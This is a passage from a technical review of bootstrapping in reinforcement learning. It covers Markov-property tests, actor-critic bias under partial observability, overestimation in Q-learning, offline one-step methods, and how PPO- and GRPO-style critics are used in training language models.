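The first bracket is the error in predicting the next observation from the present, and the second is the error in reconstructing the previous step from the present. Once the present is known, the two errors should be unrelated. Shi and colleagues estimate both expectations with random forests, which average many decision trees. The equation still holds if only one of the two predictions is right, which makes the test less sensitive to errors in the forests. For $f$ and $g$ they use sine and cosine waves with random frequencies, so the test can detect many kinds of dependence. They repeat the calculation for 100 random pairs and for longer time lags, then compare the largest result with what chance would produce. They prove that the false-alarm rate approaches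 the chosen level as the data grow, provided the forests become accurate quickly enough.

The test can also help choose how much history to include in the state. The learner starts with one observation and adds earlier ones until the test no longer rejects. Shi and colleagues applied this to hourly records of six people with type 1 diabetes over eight weeks. The test rejected one, two and three hours of history but did not reject four, with a p-value of 0.068. A treatment policy based on four hours also had the highest estimated value, −52.6, compared with −90.8 for one hour. But the value for eight hours was nearly as high, at −54.9, and all these values are themselves bootstrapped estimates, from three patients at a time.

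They also tried the test on a problem where no fixed amount of history makes the state Markov. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and an agent that listens hears it behind the correct door 70% of the time. With 50 to 200 episodes and a 10% significance level, the test rejected the Markov property well over half the time in almost all cases. It rejected more often with more episodes and less often with longer histories. When they added the tiger's true position to the state, the false-alarm rate was close to the intended level.

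Their test pairs the future with only one past step at a time, so it would miss the parity check. Neither colour predicts the outcome by itself, so these averages are all zero, and the procedure would accept a single observation as sufficient.

*Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (2023) replaces the random forests with deep generative networks. In *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi (2025) considers the newer test's p-values more reliable because the earlier test sometimes raises too many false alarms. On the diabetes data, the newer test gave p-values of 0.030 for three hours and 0.240 for four. It therefore also selects four hours at the 5% level, but at the 1% level used in the original analysis, it would have selected three hours or fewer.

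*Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes a simpler score from partial correlations between observations at different times. Mysore's score, also simpler, is described in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It uses a random forest to remove what the present can predict, then checks whether a regression on earlier observations predicts the remainder. In an experiment that added noise correlated over time to simulated control tasks, the noise reduced reward in 13 of 16 combinations of task and algorithm. The score detected the violation in 7 of the 16, so it missed at least 6 harmful cases.

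These tests also check a stronger condition than bootstrapping needs. Suppose the page after the shop's checkout has the same colour scheme as the design the visitor first saw. The design then helps to predict the next observation, so with enough data a Markov test should reject the Markov assumption. But if buyers from all designs are equally likely to complete the purchase, the TD estimates have no bias.

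A more relevant test would apply Mysore's second step to the TD errors and check whether the past predicts them. At the parcel hub, a parcel's origin predicts the TD error, which averages −0.75 for parcels from A and about +0.11 for the rest. The test must cover enough history to include the predictor, which at the junction of the T-maze is a colour seen six steps earlier.

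## What happens to a policy trained against a critic that learns from itself?

Most of the comparisons so far kept the policy fixed while the learner estimated its value. In an *actor-critic* method, the policy (the actor) also changes. The critic estimates how good each action is, the policy shifts toward the actions with the highest estimates, and the critic then learns from the new policy's data. An error in the critic can therefore change the behaviour that produces the critic's training data.

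It can also change the critic's targets before any new data arrives. A one-step target includes the estimated value of the action the policy would take next. Suppose that in some state the policy switches from an action with an estimated value of 3 to one with an estimated value of 5. Every target that passes through that state then rises by $2\gamma$, even if the 5 is a mistake. With the critic held fixed, the shift in a target is

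$$\Delta y=\gamma\,\big[Q(s',\pi_{\text{new}}(s'))-Q(s',\pi_{\text{old}}(s'))\big]$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Policies move toward high estimates, so these shifts are mostly upward. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that penalizes their typical size during training.

### Where the loop comes to rest

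Idil Gözel's August 2026 preprint, *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, solves this loop exactly for a small control problem that resembles holding a boat over a mark in a changing current. The controller measures the boat's distance from the mark but not the current, and it sets the motor's speed 20 times per unit of time. The current stays correlated with its past values for about one unit of time. The penalty is the squared distance plus the squared motor speed.

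The policy sets the motor speed to $-k$ times the distance, where $k$ is the *gain*, and adds random exploration during training. The best gain is 1.649, which gives a cost of 0.2196. An ideal controller, which estimates the current from past observations, has a cost of 0.1989, so the best policy of this simple form has a cost only 10.4% higher.

The critic predicts future cost from a constant, the distance and the squared distance. The true value function is quadratic, so these features introduce no approximation error. The only fault is aliasing, because the critic's inputs don't include the current. Even so, the expected update of a one-step actor-critic learner is zero only at a gain of 24.79, where the cost is 0.2964, 35% above that of the best simple policy.

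This happens because the boat is usually off the mark when the current is pushing it away. The motor pulls it back, the two forces nearly cancel, and the distance hardly changes from one observation to the next. The coefficient on squared distance, which Gözel calls the *curvature* of the critic, settles at

$$\theta=\frac{\text{cost of one step per unit of squared distance}}{1-\gamma\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between successive distances. At the best gain the numerator is $0.05\times(1+1.649^2)=0.186$, the discount is 0.9975 and the correlation is about 0.9957, so the curvature is 16.7. With no current, the motor would remove about 8% of the distance at each step. The correlation would then be 0.918 and the curvature about 1.2.

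One-step bootstrapping extrapolates the slow change over a single step indefinitely. If the correlation fell by the same factor at every step, it would still be 0.92 after 20 steps, but in the model it is about 0.6 because the current has changed by then.

Bootstrapping inflates the critic's curvature about fivefold. By the model's equations, averaging over the currents that accompany each distance, as Monte Carlo would, gives a curvature of about 3. Gözel gives the true curvature as 1.11, which would make the critic's figure 15 times too large, but that is roughly the curvature for a fixed current, and in this problem the current and the distance rise and fall together.

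The inflated estimate then drives the policy's gain too high. In the expected update at the best gain, the term for extra motor effort is about 1.6, while the term for the future cost that the critic predicts this effort will avoid is about 16.6. The gain therefore rises until the two terms balance at 24.79. At that gain, the boat barely leaves the mark, and nearly all the cost comes from the motor effort used to cancel the current. If the critic also receives the current as an input, the update settles at the best gain, even though the policy still receives only the distance.

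These results describe the average update. Gözel does not prove that an actual run, with its random steps, converges to the same point. Six simulated runs started at the best gain, and all of them moved away from it, reaching a gain of about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps. The averaged equations predicted 6.0.

### A longer lookahead as a cure

With lambda-returns, the update still settles at a gain of 20.55 for $\lambda=0.9$ and 17.7 for $\lambda=0.95$, and the extra cost is about a third. At $\lambda=0.99$ the extra cost is 1.5%. At $\lambda=0.999$ the gain is 1.55, which is just below the best value because of discounting.

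The change happens when the lookahead exceeds the current's memory. The average lookahead is about one unit of time at $\lambda=0.95$, the same as the memory, and about four at 0.99. Across several versions of the problem, the extra cost had halved by the time the lookahead reached 1.9 to 3.4 times the memory. A value of $\lambda$ that is safe in one environment can therefore be unsafe in another. At $\lambda=0.97$, the extra cost is 29.6% in the original problem but 3.9% when the current's memory is half as long.

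Gözel also trained neural networks with PPO, using five runs of ten million steps for each setting. Some networks received only the latest distance, while others received the last 32, which were enough to estimate the current.

| | Median cost, latest distance only | Median cost, last 32 distances |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0.9$ | 0.3175 | 0.3165 |
| $\lambda=0.99$ | 0.2338 | 0.2265 |

The extra observations made little difference, and no run beat the best simple policy, although the networks with 32 observations had enough information to do so. In the T-maze, by contrast, remembering a colour removes the bias, but there the memory was part of the state, whereas a network has to learn to use the observations it receives. Extra observations did help at $\lambda=0.9$ in an earlier implementation by Gözel, so the result may depend on implementation details.

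Before one experiment, Gözel wrote down a prediction that keeping exploration noise high would prevent the failure at $\lambda=0.9$. The prediction was wrong in all five runs. In three of them the gain rose and then collapsed toward zero, which the theory does not explain. The neural network evidence also comes from a single family of environments and one algorithm, so it supports the mechanism but can't show how common the mechanism is.

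### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

A policy that looks for the highest estimate creates a bias even when the state is complete and the estimates have no bias of their own. The clearest case is Q-learning, which bootstraps from the best-looking next action:

$$\text{target}=R_{t+1}+\gamma\max_a Q(S_{t+1},a)$$

Suppose a state has ten actions, all with a true value of 0, and each value estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54. That average is about 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with 100. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) describes Q-learning as estimating the expected maximum instead of the maximum expected value.

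The largest of several value estimates can be too high even if their errors aren't random or independent. If $m$ actions are equally good and their errors add up to zero with a mean square of $C$, the largest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, or 1/3 for ten actions with $C=1$. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved this bound in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. They also fitted a curve for each action to exact, noise-free values at a few states, using a different set of states for each action. The largest fitted value was above the true value at almost every state. More flexible curves fitted the sampled states perfectly but led to larger overestimates between them.

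Bootstrapping then passes the overestimate back. Suppose every state has ten worthless actions, every reward is 0, the discount is 0.99, and each backup adds fresh errors of the same size. After $k$ backups the average overestimate in the targets is

$$1.54\,(\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^k)$$

The expected error is 1.5 after one backup, 3.0 after two, 14.6 after ten and 97 after 100, and it approaches a limit of about 152. If the target averaged the ten estimates instead of taking the highest, the expected error would stay at zero.

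Overestimation harms the policy only when it differs enough between actions to change their ranking, so an overestimate of 152 everywhere would do no harm. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 1 and stop, or move to a state with ten actions that are each worth 0. After one Q-learning backup, the estimated value of the move averages 1.52, so the agent will often choose it over the reward. States with more actions or less reliable estimates are overestimated more.

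### Choosing with one estimate and checking with another

*Double Q-learning* keeps two sets of value estimates, trained on separate experience. It chooses the action with the highest estimate in one set and takes that action's value from the other. In the ten-action example, the chosen action's error in the first set is independent of its error in the second, so the average overestimate falls from 1.54 to zero.

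When the actions differ in true value, the method tends to underestimate instead. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, again with independent unit errors. The ordinary maximum averages 1.20. With two sets of estimates, the first picks the better action 76% of the time, so the second gives an average value of 0.76. Both miss the correct value of 1 by a similar amount, but *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) points out that overestimates are more likely to spread, because a maximizing policy selects them.

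Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the idea to deep Q-networks in Double DQN, where the current network chooses the action and the target network estimates that action's value. On Atari games, ordinary DQN often predicted far more reward than its policy earned, even though the games are deterministic and the network is flexible. In two games with extreme overestimates, scores fell when the overestimates began. Double DQN's predictions were much closer to the actual returns, and it scored much higher on several games.

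But the target network is an older copy of the same network, so the two share many errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes a version that trains two value functions, each bootstrapping from the other. This version reduced overestimation further and outperformed Double DQN in aggregate across 57 Atari games.

### Actions that nobody took

An agent that collects its own data has some protection against these errors. If it overrates an action, it tries the action, gets a worse result than it predicted and lowers the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't test its estimates this way. For example, the data may only show what happened when a robot moved its arm slowly, while the new policy moves it fast. The critic's targets then depend on a value for the fast movement, which the network has to extrapolate. If that value is too high, the policy chooses the fast movement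 and bootstrapping carries the error to earlier states, but no outcome in the data can correct it.

In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) treated the critic's errors as an extra reward. Let $\varepsilon(s,a)$ be the error that each backup adds at a state and action, and suppose it is the same for every policy trained on the data. Then

$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\right]$$

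Training a policy to maximize $\hat Q$ favors actions whose value $\hat Q$ overestimates as well as actions that earn high reward. Each round of improvement can move the policy further from the data, where the errors are usually larger.

They illustrated this with a grid that has one good state, with a reward of 1, and many bad states, whose rewards average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose 20 of the bad states appear in the data once each. The highest of those 20 rewards will be about 1.37 on average, so that bad state will tend to look better than the good one. In their simulation, the policy was best after the first round of improvement. Later rounds reused the same data and moved the policy toward bad states whose sampled rewards happened to be high.

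The same pattern appeared on a simulated running robot. As training went on, the critic increasingly overestimated the values of the policy's actions. New critics trained on separate data for the same policies did not show this overestimation, although their squared errors grew as the policies moved away from the data. The error therefore comes partly from a lack of data for the new actions and partly from repeated optimization against the same mistakes.

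### Pessimism, or stopping after one improvement

Early remedies kept the bootstrapping but made the learner more cautious. Some methods kept the policy close to the recorded actions. Others trained the critic to give low values to actions with little support in the data. Both approaches require choosing how much caution to apply. Too much makes the policy mostly imitate the data, and too little lets the critic overestimate values again. The right amount is hard to choose because uncertainty estimates from neural networks are poor for unfamiliar states.

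Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, which estimates the value of the policy that collected the data and then improves that policy once. They called this a *one-step* algorithm, where "step" means a round of policy improvement, not the length of the target. The critic still bootstraps, but it evaluates only the policy that collected the data, never the improved one, so the next actions in its targets resemble recorded ones.

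They compared this with a *multi-step* version, which repeats the full cycle several times, and an *iterative* version, which alternates small updates to the critic and the policy. All three used the same rule for staying close to the data. The table shows some of their scores on simulated robots (higher is better). The "medium" data came from a moderately good policy and the "random" data from random actions.

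| Robot and data | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Hopper, random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

The one-step algorithm did best on all the medium data, while repeated improvement did better on most of the random data. Random actions cover more possibilities, which reduces the critic's errors, and the policy that produced them is a poor guide to what a good policy could achieve. On mixtures of the two kinds of HalfCheetah data, the one-step algorithm needed surprisingly little medium data to outperform repeated improvement.

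Its weakness is that it values every action as if the old behaviour will continue afterwards. Suppose one action earns 1 and ends the episode, and another leads to a state where the right choice earns 10 and any other choice earns nothing. If the old policy made the right choice only 5% of the time, the critic values the second action at 0.5, so the new policy takes the 1, even though it would have made the right choice in the later state and earned 10.

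*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL), a compromise from the same period, uses only recorded actions in its targets but estimates the value of the better ones instead of their average. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as a one-step method whose value updates nevertheless follow the equations for the best policy.

### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has not shown that any one method is clearly best. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argued that many published comparisons were unfair because researchers tuned their methods by running policies in the real test environment, often without reporting how many times. This practice makes a method that needs careful tuning look better than it would with a fixed data set alone. They reimplemented a range of methods, measured performance at different tuning budgets, and concluded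 that no earlier method did well on every data set.

The 2021 results come from testing six settings for each algorithm. The iterative version was much more sensitive to its setting, so its disadvantage would probably be larger for someone who could not test several.

Estimating the value of the recorded behaviour remained useful on harder tasks. SHARSA, from Park and colleagues' billion-transition robot study, uses a critic that makes this estimate to pick the best of several intermediate goals resembling those in the data, though its success can't be credited to the critic alone.

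In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) split one large change in the policy into several smaller ones. They started from TD3+BC, a standard method that rewards the policy for high critic values and penalizes distance from the recorded actions. Their version trains four policies in sequence, where the first stays close to the data and each later one stays close to the policy before it. The average scores over nine simulated robot tasks depended on how far the settings allowed the policy to move.

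| Allowed change | TD3+BC | Four smaller changes |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Medium | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Large | 19.3 | 41.4 |

The gain may come largely from the critic's targets. Only the first of the four policies supplies the next actions for bootstrapping, and it stays closer to the recorded actions than the single TD3+BC policy does. When Choi and colleagues tied the later policies to the first instead of to one another, the average score changed by less than a point. But they did not measure whether the critic was more accurate. With an IQL critic, extra policies helped on some tasks and caused failures on others.

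Some methods drop bootstrapping from the critic. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) describes a one-step method for industrial plants that fits a Monte Carlo critic to past operation. At run time, it searches for the action with the highest predicted value among those with enough support in the data. The policy's choices therefore don't affect the critic's targets, but each action is still valued as if historical practice will continue afterwards.

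*QPILOTS* (2026) compared four critics for steering a large pretrained policy in an online robot experiment. SARSA, which bootstraps from the action the robot actually took next, did best, reaching a 90% success rate after 500,000 training steps. The Monte Carlo critic learned more slowly at first because large negative returns dominated the early data, and IQL was unstable as the data changed. SARSA also didn't need to query the slow pretrained policy for every target. The comparison covered only one task.

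## How much do critics for language models bootstrap, and does it pay?

PPO, the algorithm used in the lambda-discrepancy memory experiments, was also a standard way to train early chatbots by reinforcement learning. Its critic is typically a copy of the language model with one extra output, a number that predicts the final reward. The training program can use these predictions in the targets that train the critic, in the advantages that train the policy, or in both. Since 2025, several research groups have stopped bootstrapping the critic's targets, but they disagree more about whether to bootstrap the policy's advantages.

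### Texts that never merge

A language model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. *GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) adopts the usual formulation, in which the state is the whole text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. Adding the same token to the same text always gives the same new text, so the only randomness is in the policy's choices. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, usually without a discount. The value of an unfinished response is therefore the chance that the model will go on to answer correctly.

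Every text has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its last token, so the possible texts form a tree whose branches never rejoin. Any response that reaches a given text has passed through all its earlier stages, so every coupling in Cheikhi and Russo's pooling theorem equals 1. A critic that kept a separate value for each text would therefore produce the same estimates under TD and Monte Carlo. This is an inference from the theorem, not a finding about real critics. For example, suppose four responses share their first 50 tokens. Three continue with "Let", and two of those end in a correct answer. The fourth continues with "We" and ends in a wrong one. Monte Carlo estimates the value of the shared text as 2/4 = ½, and TD(0) estimates it as ¾ × ⅔ + ¼ × 0 = ½.

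Such a table would be almost useless anyway, because nearly every long text occurs only once. A real critic is a neural network that gives similar values to similar texts, so bootstrapping can help or harm only through this generalisation. Suppose two responses reach the same quadratic equation by different routes. If the network gives them the same value, it treats them as merged branches, and TD can pool what happens afterwards, as it did at the web shop's checkout. But if one of the equations has a sign error and the network still values both alike, the resulting value error is like leakage through a wall, and bootstrapping carries it back to earlier text.

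The tree argument also requires the critic to read the whole text. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to operate phones, and the agent's input covers only its most recent interactions. If the agent deleted a file 20 screens ago and its input goes back 10 screens, the critic can't tell whether the file still exists, which is another case of aliasing. If the critic had the complete record of actions and screens, hidden state on the phone wouldn't cause aliasing.

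### How far back the final reward reaches

PPO usually computes advantages by *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which is the lambda-return minus the critic's current prediction:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

With no discount and a single reward $R$ at the end, each TD error is the change in the critic's prediction, except for the last, which is $R$ minus the last prediction. At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, as they did for the drive home, and the advantage is $R-V(s_t)$.

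Suppose the critic's predictions over a four-token response are 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7, and the answer is correct. The TD errors are 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The first token's advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at $\lambda=1$, about 0.44 at $\lambda=0.95$ and 0.1 at $\lambda=0$.

At $\lambda=1$ the critic only supplies a *baseline*, an amount the program subtracts from the reward. The baseline doesn't depend on which token the policy chooses next, so a bad one makes the policy's updates noisier without changing their average direction. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the advantage also includes the critic's predictions for later texts, which do depend on the chosen token. If the critic overrates the text after one token more than the text after another, the policy can learn to prefer the wrong token.

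The usual setting of 0.95 comes from simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout the episode. In a long response, this setting gives the final reward almost no weight, as this table shows.

| $\lambda$ | Reward 100 tokens away | 1,000 tokens away | 4,000 tokens away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 8 × 10⁻⁹⁰ |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
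| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the critic's targets also use λ = 0.95, the outcome can influence the targets for early tokens only through a chain of the critic's predictions at later tokens. The average lookahead is 20 tokens, and a 4,000-token response is 200 times as long.

### Comparing whole responses instead

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, has no critic. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response gets the advantage

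$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division and gives +0.75 and −0.25. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing.

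GRPO is a Monte Carlo method that gives every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose a response has a 25% chance of success until token 500, where the model makes an error it can't recover from, and the response ends at token 2,000 with a wrong answer. The table compares the advantages under Dr. GRPO with those from two critics. The accurate critic's prediction drops from 0.25 to 0 at the error. The late critic's prediction drops only at token 1,900, when the wrong answer is nearly complete.

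| | Token 100 | Token 500 (the slip) | Token 1,500 | Token 1,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Accurate critic, $\lambda=1$ | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate critic, $\lambda=0.95$ | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Late critic, $\lambda=1$ | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Late critic, $\lambda=0.95$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

(The zeros in the rows for $\lambda=0.95$ are rounded.) With an accurate critic, bootstrapping penalizes only the slip. With the late critic, the slip is not penalized, and the policy instead learns to avoid writing down the answer that followed from it. GRPO penalizes the slip along with 1,999 tokens that did not cause the error. The penalties on those other tokens average out, but only over many responses.

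Parthasarathi and colleagues point out that the group's average estimates the value at the prompt, so it becomes less accurate as the response goes on. They kept the group average but weighted tokens with a scheme modelled on the lambda-return, which raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by more than 3 points over GRPO. Their method doesn't use predictions in its targets, so a gain from lambda-style weights isn't necessarily a gain from bootstrapping.

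### Separate lambdas for the critic and the policy

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) investigated why PPO fails on problems that need thousands of tokens of reasoning. They found that with the usual settings, a model's responses became much shorter as soon as training began, and its accuracy fell.

Yuan and colleagues trace part of the problem to the critic's starting point. Developers usually start the critic as a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score only finished responses and tends to give less complete ones lower scores. The critic therefore predicts more reward as the response gets longer, whatever the text says. This makes most of the TD errors positive and biases the advantages of early tokens the most, and they blame the collapse in length on this pattern. To correct it, they freeze the policy at first and train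 the critic on Monte Carlo returns until its predictions settle.

The other part of the problem is the vanishing weight on the final reward. Their method, VC-PPO, uses $\lambda=1$ for the critic's targets and 0.95 for the policy's advantages. They reason that fitting a critic is a regression, which tolerates noisy targets, whereas noise does more harm to the policy's updates.

They tested this on a model with 32 billion parameters and problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With the critic's lambda fixed at 1, the policy's lambda made a large difference:

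| Policy's $\lambda$ | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score (%) | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |

This is the study's best evidence that some bootstrapping helps the policy. The evidence for the critic's setting is weaker than it looks. The table also gives 29.4% for VC-PPO "without" separate lambdas, and that version's results match those for a policy lambda of 1 on three of the four measures reported. It probably used a lambda of 1 for both the policy and the critic. If so, it tests the policy's lambda again and does not show whether Monte Carlo targets help the critic.

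Yuan and colleagues also argue that the policy can use any critic here without biasing its updates. However, their derivation removes only the prediction for the current text. Whenever lambda is below 1, the target still includes predictions for later texts, and errors in those predictions can bias the update.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both remedies and let the policy's lambda depend on the response's length $l$:

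$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

The average lookahead is $1/(1-\lambda)=\alpha l$ tokens, a fixed fraction of the response length $l$. The paper sets $\alpha$ to 0.05, so $\lambda$ is 0.8 for a response of 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.995 for 4,000. It also reports AIME 2024 scores with one component removed at a time.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without pretraining the critic | 11 |
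| VAPO without separate lambdas | 33 |
| VAPO with a fixed policy lambda | 45 |
| DAPO, a critic-free method | 50 |
| Complete VAPO | 60 |

Three runs of the full VAPO method all peaked at 60 or 61. Its 10-point lead over DAPO doesn't measure the value of a critic alone, because VAPO also makes other changes. One is an extra loss that trains the policy to imitate its own correct responses, and without that loss VAPO scored 54.

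The explanation for the adaptive lambda is less convincing than the result. *VAPO* objects to a fixed 0.95 because it leaves a reward 100 tokens away with a weight of 0.006, which is effectively zero. But at the start of a response, the weight that the adaptive formula leaves for the final reward is about

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}\right)^{l}\approx e^{-1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=0.05$ this is two billionths, however long the response is. For responses of fewer than 400 tokens, the formula gives a lambda below 0.95. The 15-point gain therefore can't come from training early tokens directly on the outcome. It may come from the longer lookahead, which for a 4,000-token response is 200 tokens instead of 20.

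Such heavy bootstrapping can work because the critic is trained by regression on final rewards, so an error in one prediction doesn't enter the training target of another. The policy's advantages still contain the critic's errors, but those errors haven't built up through a chain of thousands of predictions, as they did in the combination-lock experiment.

### Critics trained on outcomes

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tested the critic's target more directly. They trained a small model on 1,460 problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a sound method should reach nearly 100% on them. They monitored the critic by its *explained variance*,

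$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{target}-\text{prediction})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{target})}$$

which is 1 for a perfect fit. When the critic's targets used $\lambda=0.99$, the explained variance quickly approached 1, yet training remained unstable. Those targets consist largely of the critic's own earlier predictions, which are easy to reproduce whether or not they are right. This is the trap of the small Bellman error again, in a measure that practitioners routinely watch. With the final reward as the target, training was steadier and faster, and the explained variance measured something real.

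They also found that an ordinary critic often predicted impossible rewards, below 0 or above 1. Restricting its output to the range from 0 to 1 made training much more stable when the policy's advantage estimates used bootstrapping.

Qi and colleagues kept some bootstrapping for the policy. A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on new problems fell after an early peak. With $\lambda=1$, accuracy did not fall in this way, but learning was slower. The length-adaptive formula with $\alpha=0.4$ gave the best compromise. On larger sets of problems, and with models of up to 30 billion parameters, the full recipe matched or beat a group-based method. Both methods used the same total number of responses, but the recipe with the critic used one per prompt and the group-based method used 16.

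Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, go further and advise against lowering $\lambda$ when training language models. They used $\lambda=1$ for both critic and policy, so their critic is purely a baseline. To improve the baseline, they gave the critic information that the policy doesn't receive, such as a puzzle's solution. This adds no bias, because the solution is fixed before the policy chooses any tokens.

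Venkatraman and colleagues compared the group's average reward, an ordinary critic, and a critic with the extra information as baselines for a model with 4 billion parameters. The ordinary critic beat the group average on a mixture of reasoning puzzles but did slightly worse on predicting what programs do. The informed critic beat both on every task. Its largest gain over the ordinary critic was in sudoku, where judging a half-filled grid without the solution means more or less solving it. Each result rests on two or three runs. The experiments used no bootstrapping, so it can't explain the gains. They also tried mixing the critic's prediction with the group average in whatever proportion best predicted the rewards, which protects the policy while the critic is still inaccurate.

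Some of the phone agent's episodes stop early for outside reasons, such as a system crash. In theory, the learner should fill in the missing return with the critic's prediction. If the agent had a 40% chance of success when the phone crashed, the right target is 0.4. Beechey and colleagues compared this with treating the episode as a failure, worth 0. The agent learned faster and reached a higher success rate when these episodes counted as failures.

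They suggest that a predictable, pessimistic error may be safer than an unreliable prediction. In the same study, the policy collapsed immediately when the critic started with random weights, unless the critic was first trained for 30 steps or started by predicting 0.1 everywhere. But the experiments covered only eight tasks, which Beechey and colleagues chose partly because the agent often failed at them, so zero was a reasonable guess for an interrupted episode. Using zero may also have discouraged slow behaviour, if longer episodes were more likely to crash. For an agent that usually succeeds, counting every crash as a failure would be a much larger error.

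### When does a critic earn its cost?

Most of these studies compare methods at a single *batch size*, the number of responses used for each policy update. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) varied it in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They used the same policy update rule for PPO and GRPO. All their critics received extra information and learned from Monte Carlo targets, so bootstrapping was used only in the policy's advantages. They used the length-adaptive formula at three levels, which span much of the range other researchers have chosen.

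| $\alpha$ | Used by | Weight of the final reward at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | *VAPO* | 0.000000002 |
| 0.1 | Wei and colleagues (heavy bootstrapping) | 0.000045 |
| 0.4 | Qi and colleagues | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | Wei and colleagues (moderate) | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | Wei and colleagues (light) | 0.51 |
| No bootstrapping | Venkatraman and colleagues | 1 |

For mathematics, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on responses of up to 4,096 tokens. These are its average scores, in percent, on five benchmarks over three runs.

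| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy | PPO, moderate | PPO, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

The critic helped with small batches. With batches of 1,024 responses or more, GRPO beat heavy bootstrapping by one to two points, and neither of the other two levels of bootstrapping beat GRPO. At 4,096 responses, GRPO tied with both, meaning the differences were at most two standard errors. At the smallest batches, the levels of bootstrapping also differed from each other by at most two standard errors, so those differences are suggestive at best.

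The longer task was completing jobs in a computer terminal, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. On this task, a 4-billion-parameter model scored as follows.

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, moderate | PPO, light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

GRPO caught up only at the largest batch, 2,048. Wei and colleagues trained each of these nine models once, so the tie there is based on three runs. Their standard errors cover repeated tests of the same trained model and don't include variation between training runs.

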